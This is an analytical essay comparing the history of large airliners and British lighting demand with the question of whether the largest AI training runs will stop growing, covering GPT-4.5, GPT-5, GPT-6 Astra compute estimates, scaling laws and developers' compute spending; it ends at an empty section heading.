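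Some of the A380's problems were specific to that aircraft. It arrived late, just before the 2008 recession, with a heavy wing designed to suit an even longer version and engines a generation behind those of the 787. Emirates asked Airbus to fit newer engines, which would have restored much of the A380's cost advantage per seat, but Airbus could not find enough other customers to justify the investment. Better engines were available for aircraft of any size, but they increased the value of smaller ones more, by opening routes with too few passengers to fill a very large aircraft. Combined-cycle gas plants similarly made large steam units less attractive, and smaller AI models may yet do the same to larger ones.

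The industry kept growing after its largest aircraft stopped getting larger. Boeing and Airbus together built about three jets every two days in the 1990s, by Wilson's count, and they build more today. Large aircraft also remained valuable in some places. After the pandemic, several airlines took A380s out of storage because new twin-engine jets were arriving late and airports such as Heathrow had no spare landing slots. When an airline cannot add another flight, using a larger aircraft is still one of the few ways to carry more people.

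## Household lighting, where demand grew more slowly than price fell

Lighting shows how total use of a service changes as it becomes cheap, though it has no single flagship comparable to the A380. As the price of light fell in the nineteenth century, British consumers bought so much more of it that their total spending rose. In the twentieth century the price fell even faster, but use did not grow enough to offset the fall, and spending declined. The long British record covers offices, factories and streets as well as homes, because early statistics rarely separate them. Figures for households alone exist only for recent decades.

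### Three centuries of British lighting

A lumen is a unit of visible light, and a lumen-hour is one lumen for one hour. A wax candle emits about 13 lumens. A 100-watt incandescent bulb emits around 1,600, according to Our World in Data's *The price for lighting in the United Kingdom* (2026).

Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, reconstructed what British consumers paid for light and how much they used. They took candle prices from the records of institutions such as Eton College, Greenwich Hospital and the Navy, and prices of gas, petroleum and electricity from parliamentary papers and ministry statistics. They then estimated, partly by judgement, how much of each fuel people used for lighting, and converted these amounts into lumen-hours using the efficiency of lamps at the time.

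The table gives their figures in pounds of the year 2000. The last two columns follow from the others.

| Year | Price per million lumen-hours | Income per person | Light per person, lumen-hours | Spending on light per person | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | £8,000 | £1,750 | 1,100 | £9 | 0.5% |
| 1850 | £2,600 | £1,500 | 13,000 | £34 | 2.3% |
| 1900 | £250 | £3,200 | 255,000 | £64 | 2.0% |
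| 1950 | £18 | £5,400 | 3.1 million | £56 | 1.0% |
| 2000 | £2.50 | £17,000 | 13 million | £33 | 0.2% |

In 1800 the average person used as much light in a year as one wax candle gives in 85 hours. By 2000 the average person used as much as a 100-watt bulb gives when it burns for 22 hours a day. (Fouquet and Pearson put it at four hours a day, but a bulb would have to give about 8,900 lumens to produce that much light in four hours.) In 2000 people used 51 times more light than in 1900 and spent half as much on it, though their incomes had grown fivefold.

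### How the appetite for light changed

To separate the effects of price and income on how much light people bought, Fouquet and Pearson fitted a statistical model to every 50-year period from 1715–65 to 1958–2008, moving forward one year at a time. The model assumes that light use per person has a stable long-run relationship with income and price, and returns to it after a disturbance. The elasticity for each year is the average of the estimates from every period that includes that year.

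From 1750 to the 1840s, the price elasticity of demand for lighting was about −1.2, so a 10 percent fall in price raised use by about 12 percent. Demand was most responsive to price in the 1860s, when the elasticity reached −1.7. Its magnitude fell below 1 around 1900, and the elasticity then stayed mostly between −0.5 and −0.7. Income elasticity, the percentage change in use for a 1 percent change in income, rose from less than 1 in the early nineteenth century to 3.3 in the 1880s and 1890s, then fell to about 1.0 by 1950 and 0.3 by 2000.

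Fouquet and Pearson suggest that a little light only relieved the darkness, while better light made new evening activities possible, such as work, study and social life. Gas lighting reached the middle classes from the 1840s, and kerosene lamps reached poorer households from the 1860s. Light became a luxury in the economist's sense, meaning that people spent a growing share of their income on it as they got richer. Once evening activities were part of ordinary life, light became a necessity, and people spent extra income on other things.

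A simple calculation tests whether demand changed. If the income and price elasticities had both been one in size, light use per person would have grown in proportion to income and in inverse proportion to price. During the nineteenth century, income grew 1.83-fold and the price fell 32-fold, so use would have risen about 59-fold (1.83 × 32), but it rose about 230-fold. During the twentieth century, income grew 5.3-fold and the price fell 100-fold, so use would have risen 530-fold, but it rose 51-fold.

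The same data can also test the estimated elasticities. With an income elasticity of *m* and a price elasticity of −*e*, use should grow by

(growth factor of income)^*m* × (factor by which price fell)^*e*.

The next table applies this formula to each half-century, using the average of Fouquet and Pearson's elasticities for the decades in it.

| Period | Predicted rise, unit elasticities | Predicted rise, estimated elasticities | Actual rise in light per person |
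|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1850 | 2.6x | 3.6x | 12x |
| 1850–1900 | 22x | 200x | 20x |
| 1900–1950 | 23x | 13x | 12x |
| 1950–2000 | 23x | 6.5x | 4.2x |

The estimates work well for 1900–1950 and reasonably well for 1950–2000, but they fail badly for the nineteenth century. Late Victorian demand grew about as fast as unit elasticities would predict. Demand had surged ahead of the fall in price earlier, when gas was replacing candles. The test is rough because each estimate averages periods that together span a century, but Fouquet and Pearson had trouble with the same years. Their model produced income elasticities of −2 to −10 for a group of periods around 1850–70, which would mean that people bought much less light as they got richer, and they left those results out. They also warn that their elasticities could be artefacts of the method.

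The Victorian peak is therefore doubtful, but the twentieth-century result does not depend on the model. Suppose that lower prices alone caused the entire 51-fold rise in the use of light after 1900. The price elasticity would then have been −ln 51 / ln 100 ≈ −0.85. If higher incomes also increased use, the elasticity was closer to zero. The same calculation for 1950–2000 gives −0.73. Unless the underlying data are badly wrong, demand in the twentieth century grew more slowly than the price fell.

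### Why an elasticity below one saves energy

A more efficient lamp lowers the price of light even if the price of electricity stays the same. If efficiency rises by a factor *k*, the energy cost of a lumen-hour falls by the same factor, and people use *k*^*e* times as much light. The energy they need is the amount of light divided by efficiency, so it changes by a factor of

*k*^*e* / *k* = *k*^(*e* − 1).

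Energy use falls when *e* is below one, because the exponent is negative, and rises when *e* is above one, which is called backfire. The table shows the effect of lamps that are five times as efficient, roughly the improvement from an incandescent bulb to a compact fluorescent one.

| Price elasticity | Light used | Energy used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | down 80% |
| −0.6 (Britain, 2000) | 2.6x | down 47% |
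| −1 | 5x | unchanged |
| −1.7 (estimate for the 1860s) | 15x | up 210% |

Better lamps still save a great deal of energy at the elasticity Fouquet and Pearson estimate for 2000, although people take a large part of the benefit as extra light. Rising incomes reduce the saving. With an income elasticity of 0.3, income growth of 2 percent a year adds about 0.6 percent a year to energy use. Lamp efficiency would have to improve by about 1.5 percent a year to offset that increase.

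Light can also get cheaper because electricity does. Each additional lumen-hour then needs as much energy as before, so energy use rises whatever the elasticity. The incandescent bulb changed little between the 1930s and the 1990s, so much of the fall in the price of light over those decades came from cheaper electricity. With an elasticity below one, electricity use could start to fall only when lamps began to improve again.

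### The case for an unlimited appetite

Tsao, Waide and Saunders (2008), in *The World’s Appetite for Light*, came to a very different conclusion. They combined Fouquet and Pearson's earlier estimates for Britain with modern data from the United States, China, Europe and other regions, including the two billion people who had no grid electricity in 1999. Over three centuries and six continents, they found that light use per person fitted a single formula:

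light per person = 0.0072 × income per person / price of light.

On this account, people spend about 0.72 percent of their income on light in every country and period, which implies an income elasticity of 1 and a price elasticity of −1. Fitting the two elasticities freely improved the fit only slightly and gave 1.08 for income and −0.90 for price. The researchers saw no sign that demand for light had levelled off, even in the richest countries.

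If the formula holds, more efficient lamps save no energy. The price of light is roughly the price of energy divided by lamp efficiency, plus an allowance for the lamps. The energy used is the amount of light divided by lamp efficiency. Substituting the formula for light consumption into this cancels out efficiency, so energy use depends only on income and the price of energy. Tsao and colleagues illustrated the result with three scenarios for 2050. With the mix of lamps used in 2005, the world would consume 338 × 10^15 lumen-hours of light a year. With fluorescent and similar lamps it would consume 537 × 10^15, and with LEDs 1,053 × 10^15. In all three scenarios, lighting would use about 7,100 terawatt-hours (TWh) of energy a year, compared with 2,700 TWh in 2005.

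A related projection in *Solid-State Lighting* (2010) attracted wider attention. It extended past behaviour to 2030 and projected that people would use ten times as much light and twice as much energy for lighting. The Economist reported that efficient lighting could increase energy use, and ended with the idea of making old-fashioned bulbs compulsory. In *Rebound effects for lighting* (2012), Saunders and Tsao replied that readers had misunderstood them. They stood by their estimate of a 100 percent rebound over 300 years, but argued for vigorously promoting efficient lamps because people would get more light even if energy use stayed the same.

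Fouquet and Pearson objected that elasticities were unlikely to stay constant through such different phases of economic development. The data in the 2008 paper support their objection, at least for Britain. The formula predicts that British light use per person would have risen about 1,100-fold between 1900 and 2000, but the paper estimates a 174-fold rise. Between 1950 and 2000, the formula predicts a 29-fold rise and the paper estimates a ninefold one. In the same data, the share of income Britons spent on light fell from 2.1 percent in 1900 to 0.3 percent in 2000.

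These errors are easy to miss because light use per person differs by a factor of 230,000 between the lowest and highest observations. On a logarithmic graph covering that range, a formula that is wrong by a factor of two or three still appears to fit well. The uncertainty range for the 0.72 percent figure is 0.39 to 1.30 percent, a factor of 3.3. That may be precise enough to summarise the move from candles to electric light, but not to show whether demand in a rich country has started to level off.

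Comparisons between countries are no more conclusive. Around 2000, Americans used 136 million lumen-hours per person and Britons used 46 million, although light cost the same in both countries and American incomes were only about 40 percent higher. People in the former Soviet Union used 39 million each, with incomes less than a quarter of Britain's. Something other than price and income, perhaps building size or the way people light offices, must account for much of the difference. The American figure shows that a rich country can use far more light than Britain did, but it doesn't show that Britain's use will grow that much.

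The two teams also disagree about British use in 2000. Fouquet and Pearson estimate 13 million lumen-hours per person, less than a third of the 46 million in the 2008 paper. Much of the gap probably comes from different assumptions about lamp efficiency. Our World in Data's *Light at Night*, which draws on Fouquet and Pearson's earlier work, gives an average of 25 lumens per watt for Britain in 2000, while Tsao and colleagues use 54 for grid electricity. By either team's figures, use grew much less in the twentieth century than unit elasticities would predict.

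### How much light people could want

Demand for light may also saturate for physical reasons. Tsao and colleagues break light use down into the brightness of a person's surroundings, the share of time the lights are on, and the area that needs lighting. The share of time cannot exceed 100 percent, and people who work in lit offices and spend evenings in lit homes already have the lights on for many of their waking hours.

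Brightness has more room to grow. Modern offices and living rooms receive about 500 lumens per square metre, which is enough for most people to see what they are doing. Outdoors, an overcast sky provides about 5,000, which most people find comfortable, and bright sunshine provides about 30,000. Ageing populations may want stronger light, and bright light can improve mood and help regulate sleep. Experts have not settled on the best level, and recommendations for similar rooms differ by up to a factor of 20. Tsao and colleagues therefore think that rich countries may be close to saturation, but that their use of light could also plausibly grow tenfold or more before reaching it.

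People might enjoy brighter lighting, but many countries limit lighting power per square metre of floor or the energy use of whole buildings, and people often choose dim light in the evening. *Lighting Technologies, Costs & Energy Demand* (Tsao, Saunders and colleagues, 2010) describes two scenarios to 2030. In one, new uses for light keep spending at 0.72 percent of income. In the other, demand saturates or governments limit it, and LEDs reduce carbon emissions.

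British light use was fairly flat in the last quarter of the twentieth century while incomes continued to rise, but Fouquet and Pearson report that it began to rise again as compact fluorescent lamps spread. The 25-year plateau therefore did not prove that demand had permanently saturated, and it may have lasted partly because lamps were not improving. Fouquet and Pearson had already warned in *Seven Centuries of Energy Services* (2006) against forecasting from past trends, because new technologies, rebound and saturation could all change them.

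People with very little light respond much more strongly to falling prices. Those without grid electricity in 1999 used about 43,000 lumen-hours a year each, a level Britain passed, per person, between 1850 and 1900. An Indian study that Fouquet and Pearson cite put the rebound for lighting in poor rural households at 50–200 percent. World demand could therefore keep growing for decades after it has levelled off in rich countries.

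### What happened when households changed their bulbs

US households used less electricity for lighting as efficient lamps spread. The *U.S. Lighting Market Characterization* surveys, prepared for the US Department of Energy, put household lighting at 208 TWh in 2001, 175 TWh in 2010 and 149 TWh in 2015. Use per person fell further, by about 36 percent from 2001 to 2015, because the population grew. The survey methods changed between editions, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

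Compact fluorescent lamps accounted for much of this early decline, and LEDs later extended it. The US Energy Information Administration found that only 4 percent of households used LEDs for most or all of their indoor lighting in 2015, but 47 percent did in 2020.

Households can use less electricity for lighting without using less light. In the American case, light per person would have stayed the same if the average lamp had become 57 percent more efficient, and risen with any larger improvement. A compact fluorescent lamp gives more than four times as much light per watt as an incandescent bulb, so households could have achieved the 57 percent improvement by getting slightly less than half of their light from compact fluorescents.

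Household surveys can show whether people used the saving to buy more light. Schleich, Mills and Dütschke (2014), in *A Brighter Future?*, asked a large sample of German households about the last bulb they had replaced, and compared the old and new bulbs' brightness and hours of use. When households replaced incandescent or halogen bulbs with compact fluorescent lamps or LEDs, the rebound averaged about 6 percent. Brighter bulbs accounted for more of it than longer hours. An earlier review of household studies, cited by Fouquet and Pearson, had found a rebound of 5–20 percent.

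These estimates are far below the 50–70 percent implied by the long-run British elasticities, but they measure something narrower. A survey about one replaced bulb does not count the lamps a household adds a few years later, or the lighting in shops, offices and streets. The long-run elasticities include all of these, along with changes in habits that take decades.

The size of the rebound affects how much electricity a lighting policy saves. Frondel and Lohmann estimated in 2011 that the European Union's ban on incandescent bulbs could save 40 TWh a year. With a 6 percent rebound, the saving would be about 38 TWh. With a price elasticity of −0.6 and lamps five times as efficient, the saving would eventually be about 24 TWh.

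The price of light in Britain appears to have fallen only slightly since 2000, so recent household use does not show how people would respond to much cheaper light. Our World in Data, using an updated series from Fouquet's *A historical perspective on energy innovation* (2026), puts the British price at £2.15 per million lumen-hours in 2023, in pounds of the year 2000. That is only 14 percent below the £2.50 that Fouquet and Pearson gave for 2000, although the two series may not correct for inflation in the same way. More expensive electricity probably cancelled most of the benefit of better lamps. At an elasticity of −0.6, that fall in price would raise the use of light by only about 9 percent, so almost all of the improvement in lamps would reduce electricity use. A fall in household electricity use under these conditions is weak evidence that people had stopped wanting more light.

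### Light outside the home

Outdoor lighting continued to grow during the same period. *Artificially Lit Surface of Earth at Night Increasing in Radiance and Extent* (Kyba et al., 2017) reports, from satellite images, that the planet's lit area grew by 2.2 percent a year between 2012 and 2016, and that the total light the satellite detected grew by 1.8 percent a year. The satellite's sensor cannot detect blue light, which white LEDs emit more of than the sodium street lamps they often replace. A city that switched to LEDs could therefore look darker from space without being darker on the ground.

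Observers on the ground recorded much faster growth. In *Citizen Scientists Report Global Rapid Reductions in the Visibility of Stars* (2023), Kyba and colleagues analysed more than 51,000 reports from volunteers who compared the night sky with star maps between 2011 and 2022. The number of visible stars fell as if the sky had brightened by 9.6 percent a year, which would double its brightness in less than eight years. This figure overstates the growth in lighting itself, because blue light scatters more in the atmosphere and badly aimed lamps brighten the sky disproportionately. Still, neither dataset suggests that people had stopped adding light outdoors.

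Better lamps also created uses that lighting statistics often leave out. Tsao and colleagues counted only light that illuminates rooms, roads and other scenes, and excluded televisions, signs and other displays that people look at directly. Most of a display's cost is the equipment, so cheaper electricity has less effect on demand for displays. Someone who replaced a ceiling bulb with an LED and bought a larger television would appear in their figures only as using less electricity for lighting.

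The evidence for a ceiling is therefore strongest for the electricity that households in rich countries use for lighting, and for the share of income people spend on light. Indoor brightness may be close to what people want, since German households that could afford much brighter bulbs chose only slightly brighter ones. But total light use has not clearly stopped growing, and outdoor use was still rising while household electricity use was falling.

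## Whether demand for the largest training run could level off

Engineering limits would allow training runs many times larger than any known today, so growth may end because developers no longer want larger ones. Users pay for what a finished model does, so a developer trains a larger model when it expects the improvement to earn more than the run costs. The histories of lighting and airliners suggest three ways that expectation could fail.

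### What each pattern would look like in the figures

Demand for the largest training run could level off in at least three ways, each of which would leave different evidence. It could become satiated, as it did for household lighting in Britain, where people bought more light as its price fell but spent less on it. Users could refuse to pay for the next step, as most air passengers did with Concorde. Or smaller models could displace the largest, as twin-engine airliners displaced the A380.

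| Pattern | Total spending on AI | Sales of the largest model | The largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satiation | Falls as prices fall | Fall along with the rest | Stops growing or shrinks |
| Refusal to pay for the next step | Steady or growing | Few, at a high price | Stops growing after an expensive attempt |
| Displacement by smaller models | Growing | Lose ground to smaller models | Stops growing while developers keep buying chips |

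The figures for 2026 suggest that demand for AI is not satiated. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter and was approaching $45 billion by May. Over the same period, the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 percent, although new chips offered more computation per dollar. If demand had been satiated, suppliers would have had spare chips and cut their prices. Still, British demand for light also grew faster than its price fell for much of the nineteenth century before slackening, so a few years of rapid growth are weak evidence about the next few decades.

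The other two patterns are harder to rule out, because total spending can keep growing under both. The best evidence about them comes from a large model that OpenAI released in 2025 and replaced within six months.

### GPT-4.5 and its smaller successor

OpenAI had used roughly 100 times more compute for each new generation of its GPT models. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was probably an attempt at the next generation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000–100,000 H100 chips for 90–165 days, at $1.50–3 per chip-hour. Epoch based the chip count partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. Taking the geometric mean of each range gives 63,000 chips, 122 days and a cost of about $390 million. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed, the training run used about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, or 13 times GPT-4's compute.

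GPT-4.5 disappointed many users. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, says he thinks OpenAI judged it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. It was also expensive to use, at $75 per million input tokens, compared with $1.25 for GPT-5, which followed in August.

GPT-5 performed better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks and probably took less compute to train, which had not happened before in the series. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this mainly to better post-training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Post-training then adapts it to particular kinds of work, partly through reinforcement learning. Most language models had received about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training.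 Around September 2024, developers found ways to teach models to reason through a problem before answering, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute.

In an illustrative example from Epoch AI, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance, which would cut the cost of the final run from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold reduction in pre-training is a rough figure, because it is based on limited data and depends on the benchmark.

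This explains how OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it did, since applying the new techniques to GPT-4.5 might have produced a still better model. Epoch AI's answer is that OpenAI lacked the time, experiments and practice problems this would have required. During reinforcement learning, a model has to attempt each problem many times, which takes longer and costs more when the model is large. OpenAI was also under pressure to release a model soon, because Anthropic was ahead in coding and people had expected a model called GPT-5 since late 2023.

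Chips were scarce too. Josh You estimated that a run of 10^27 FLOP, about the size people expected for GPT-5, would need at least 200,000 GPUs for roughly three months. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), but it also needed them for experiments and for serving users. A smaller model was also cheaper to run. Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then trained a small one to imitate it (distillation).

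Most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while the compute of the largest runs grew 5x a year. GPT-5 was an extreme case of this. Some developers trained larger models, but these were not clearly better. Transformer notes that reviewers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, despite its larger run.

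### Whether GPT-6 reversed the fall

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at a hundredth of pre-training compute would match it in eight months. After that, tripling post-training would add about as much compute as tripling the whole run did before, so developers could no longer scale up post-training without a much larger run. Epoch AI acknowledged that its prediction could be wrong if good pre-training data or practice problems for reinforcement learning ran short.

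OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company said the model's training run was its largest ever, using more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). An OpenAI research executive said the company used these GPUs for pre-training, according to *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026) from 第一财经, a Chinese business news outlet. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the chips were from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation, in a post quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026).

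OpenAI has not published the number of operations, but it can be roughly estimated from the chips. Each of these GPUs performs about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, 2.5 times as many as an H100. At 40 percent of peak, 100,000 of them perform 10^20 operations per second and would reach the total estimated for GPT-4.5 in 31 days. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports, without citing a source, that training lasted 90–120 days, and calculates a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. That duration implies 0.8–1 × 10^27 FLOP, or up to twice as much if OpenAI used faster 8-bit arithmetic.

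| Model | Release | Training compute, FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 2.7 × 10^26 | Middle of Epoch AI's ranges for chips and duration |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 0.8–2 × 10^27 | Reported chips and unconfirmed duration |

The forecast that GPT-6 would exceed GPT-4.5's training compute was therefore almost certainly right. A return to the old growth rate is much less certain. If compute had grown 5x a year after GPT-4.5, Astra would have used about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, but the estimates in the table imply growth of 2x to 3.7x a year between the two models. If OpenAI had kept increasing compute a hundredfold per generation, GPT-6 would have used 10,000 times as much as GPT-4, but it probably used 40 to 100 times as much.

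A better test would be an independent estimate of Astra's compute. Epoch AI evaluated a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026, but its list of recent work in early December had no compute estimate for either version.

Huang also said that 400,000 GPUs would come online for what follows Astra. If OpenAI used them all in one run of the same length, that run would use four times Astra's compute. Infobae describes such a run, drawing about 1.2 gigawatts, but gives no date. OpenAI could also use the new chips for experiments and to serve users, so the plan does not commit it to a single run of that size.

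### An A380 moment?

GPT-4.5 resembles the A380. It was the largest model its maker had released, and it worked, but customers preferred something smaller built with newer technology. Both also just missed an advance. The A380 had older engines, and GPT-4.5 probably finished its main training in September 2024, as the new reasoning techniques were appearing. Like Concorde, GPT-4.5 also met resistance to its price, which was 60 times that of GPT-5.

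But Airbus never built a larger airliner, while OpenAI started a larger training run within about two years. A chip shortage had made a larger run impractical in 2025, but it eased as OpenAI's computing capacity more than quadrupled that year. The techniques that gave GPT-5 its advantage also work on large models, so OpenAI could apply them to its next one without waiting for orders, whereas Airbus needed orders to justify new engines for the A380.

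A large model can also be valuable when few people use it directly. Its developer can distil it into a smaller model, or have it write training data for one, and sell the smaller model. Weak sales of the largest model therefore do not prove that the training run was a mistake. Airbus, by contrast, could not improve its medium-sized aircraft by building an A380. This practice also makes a small model's training compute harder to count, and Epoch AI asks whether the total should include the compute of the large model that produced its data.

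Astra's results do not settle whether demand for the largest training run could level off. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. The highest score has been rising by 14 points a year, so Astra's 4-point lead over Sol equals about three and a half months of progress. Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, where demand has grown especially fast.

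OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* model page lists a price of $10 per million input tokens, which is higher than GPT-5's but far below GPT-4.5's. Many users may still decide that they do not need the model. Martindale (2026), in *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, observes that cheaper models that are intelligent enough are rapidly gaining popularity. Smaller models could therefore still displace the largest ones, although the first apparent case lasted only until OpenAI had more chips.

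### What ten times the compute buys

Researchers measure pre-training by its loss, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power of training compute *C*:

loss ∝ *C*^−0.05.

Ten times the compute reduces the loss by 11 percent (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89), and a hundred times the compute reduces it by 21 percent.

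Later scaling laws add a floor. No model can predict text perfectly, since a writer could often have chosen several different words. If *E* is the loss that remains however large the model is, then

loss = *E* + *kC*^−*γ*.

*Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) re-estimates the Chinchilla law, giving a loss floor of *E* ≈ 1.82 and an exponent of *γ* ≈ 0.18 when a developer divides compute between model size and data in the best proportion. Each tenfold increase in compute then removes about a third of the loss above the floor. The table extends this law to training runs the size of Grok 4's and larger.

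| Training compute | Loss above the floor | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.071 | 1.888 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 0.047 | 1.864 |
| 5 × 10^27 FLOP | 0.031 | 1.848 |
| 5 × 10^28 FLOP | 0.021 | 1.838 |

A model with ten times Grok 4's compute would have a total loss less than 1 percent lower, far short of the 11 percent that the 2020 law implies. The exact values are unreliable, because the experiments behind the law were tens of thousands of times smaller than Grok 4, and a different mix of text would have a different floor. But under both laws, equal improvements require equal or larger multiples of compute, so each step takes far more compute than the last.

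A small reduction in loss can still be valuable. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens in ordinary text are either easy or impossible to predict. The improvement may be concentrated in the few tokens that depend on knowledge or reasoning, such as those in the next line of a proof.

Small improvements also add up over long tasks. Suppose a model makes a fatal error in 1 percent of steps, and that rate falls by a third, in line with the loss above the floor. Its chance of completing a 100-step task rises from 37 to 51 percent. Its chance of completing a 500-step task rises fivefold, from 0.7 to 3.5 percent, which is still too unreliable for most purposes. Error rates may not follow loss this closely, and a model that can notice and correct its mistakes will do better than these figures.

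Whether the improvement repays its cost depends on how much business the developer already has. At constant prices, a run ten times the size of Grok 4's would cost about $5 billion, or $4.5 billion more. If half of each extra dollar of revenue is left after the cost of serving users, the developer needs another $9 billion of revenue to cover the difference. A company with annual revenue of $45 billion would need a 20 percent increase for one year. The next tenfold step would cost about $50 billion, and the same company would need to triple its revenue.

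Large models have better economics than Concorde in one respect, because a developer can sell the same trained model to every customer and spread its cost much more widely. But like Concorde, a larger model costs more each time it is used. Under the Chinchilla rule, ten times the training compute goes with 3.2 times as many parameters, so each token takes about 3.2 times as many operations to produce. Users will pay more only for work that a smaller model does badly.

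Developers may also slow the growth of their largest runs before stopping it altogether. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, projects that a frontier model in 2031 will use only 11 times as much pre-training compute as one in 2028, or about 2.2x growth a year. The projected improvement over those three years is about a third smaller than between 2026 and 2028, partly because training data will be scarcer.

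Rivalry between laboratories could keep demand high even if the returns look poor, since a developer that falls behind may lose customers to one that keeps spending. Reinforcement learning could also keep demand high, because it gives developers another way to turn compute into better models. In 2025, though, both rivalry and reinforcement learning pushed developers towards a smaller model.

### Where the rest of the compute goes

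The final training run is a small part of what developers spend on compute. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and another $1.8 billion on running finished models for users (inference). *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI's spending with that of MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed theirs when they went public in January 2026.

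| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs of released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can copy what already works. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai does not. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video models and falls to about 12 percent without them.

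These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations, because chips sit idle more often during experiments. The OpenAI figures are less certain than the others. They come from documents that the company showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter, and Epoch AI had to make assumptions about how OpenAI spread some research costs over several years.

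Because final runs are such a small share, a developer can spend much more on compute while its largest run gets smaller. OpenAI did this in 2025. Its R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion the year it replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5. Spending on serving users (inference) grew even more. About three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending went to R&D in 2024, but R&D and inference had roughly equal shares of its compute in 2025.

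Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates show how much capacity the leading developers had by then.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
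| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

By the end of 2025, the size of the largest training run depended more on how developers chose to use their chips than on how many they had. SpaceXAI had the least compute of the five developers, yet its Grok 4 had the largest known training run. A run that size would take about 160,000 H100s three months at 40 percent of their peak speed. By the central estimates, each of the other four developers could have matched it with a sixth of its own chips or less.

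The same estimates suggest that OpenAI's flagship runs have used a shrinking share of its computing capacity. If that capacity grew steadily through 2024, the company had the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s in the middle of the year, and GPT-4.5's cluster used 20 to 50 percent of them. Astra's 100,000 GPUs were equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, which was 14 percent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 and a smaller share by the summer of 2026.

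One reason demand could level off is that chips used for training cannot serve customers at the same time. OpenAI would have to tie up Astra's cluster for months before the resulting model earned anything, while chips used for inference earn money immediately. SpaceXAI made a similar choice when it agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, about thirty times the estimated cost of training Grok 4. The deal may reflect weak demand for SpaceXAI's own models as much as doubts about larger runs.

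AI researchers are also using more inference. OpenAI's researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. These agents may speed up the search for better training methods, but they use chips that could otherwise help train the next flagship model.

Total compute cannot keep growing at the recent rate for long either. Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, and together they used 15–20 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If two companies start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, they will use more than 80 percent after five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. Epoch AI calculates that to maintain 4x growth, the world would then have to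 more than double its investment in AI infrastructure every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

The largest training run could keep growing for a while after growth in total compute slowed, because a developer could give it a larger share of the available chips. But raising that share from 14 to 70 percent of a company's compute would allow only a fivefold increase, which is one year's growth at the old rate.

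### The public record since Grok 4

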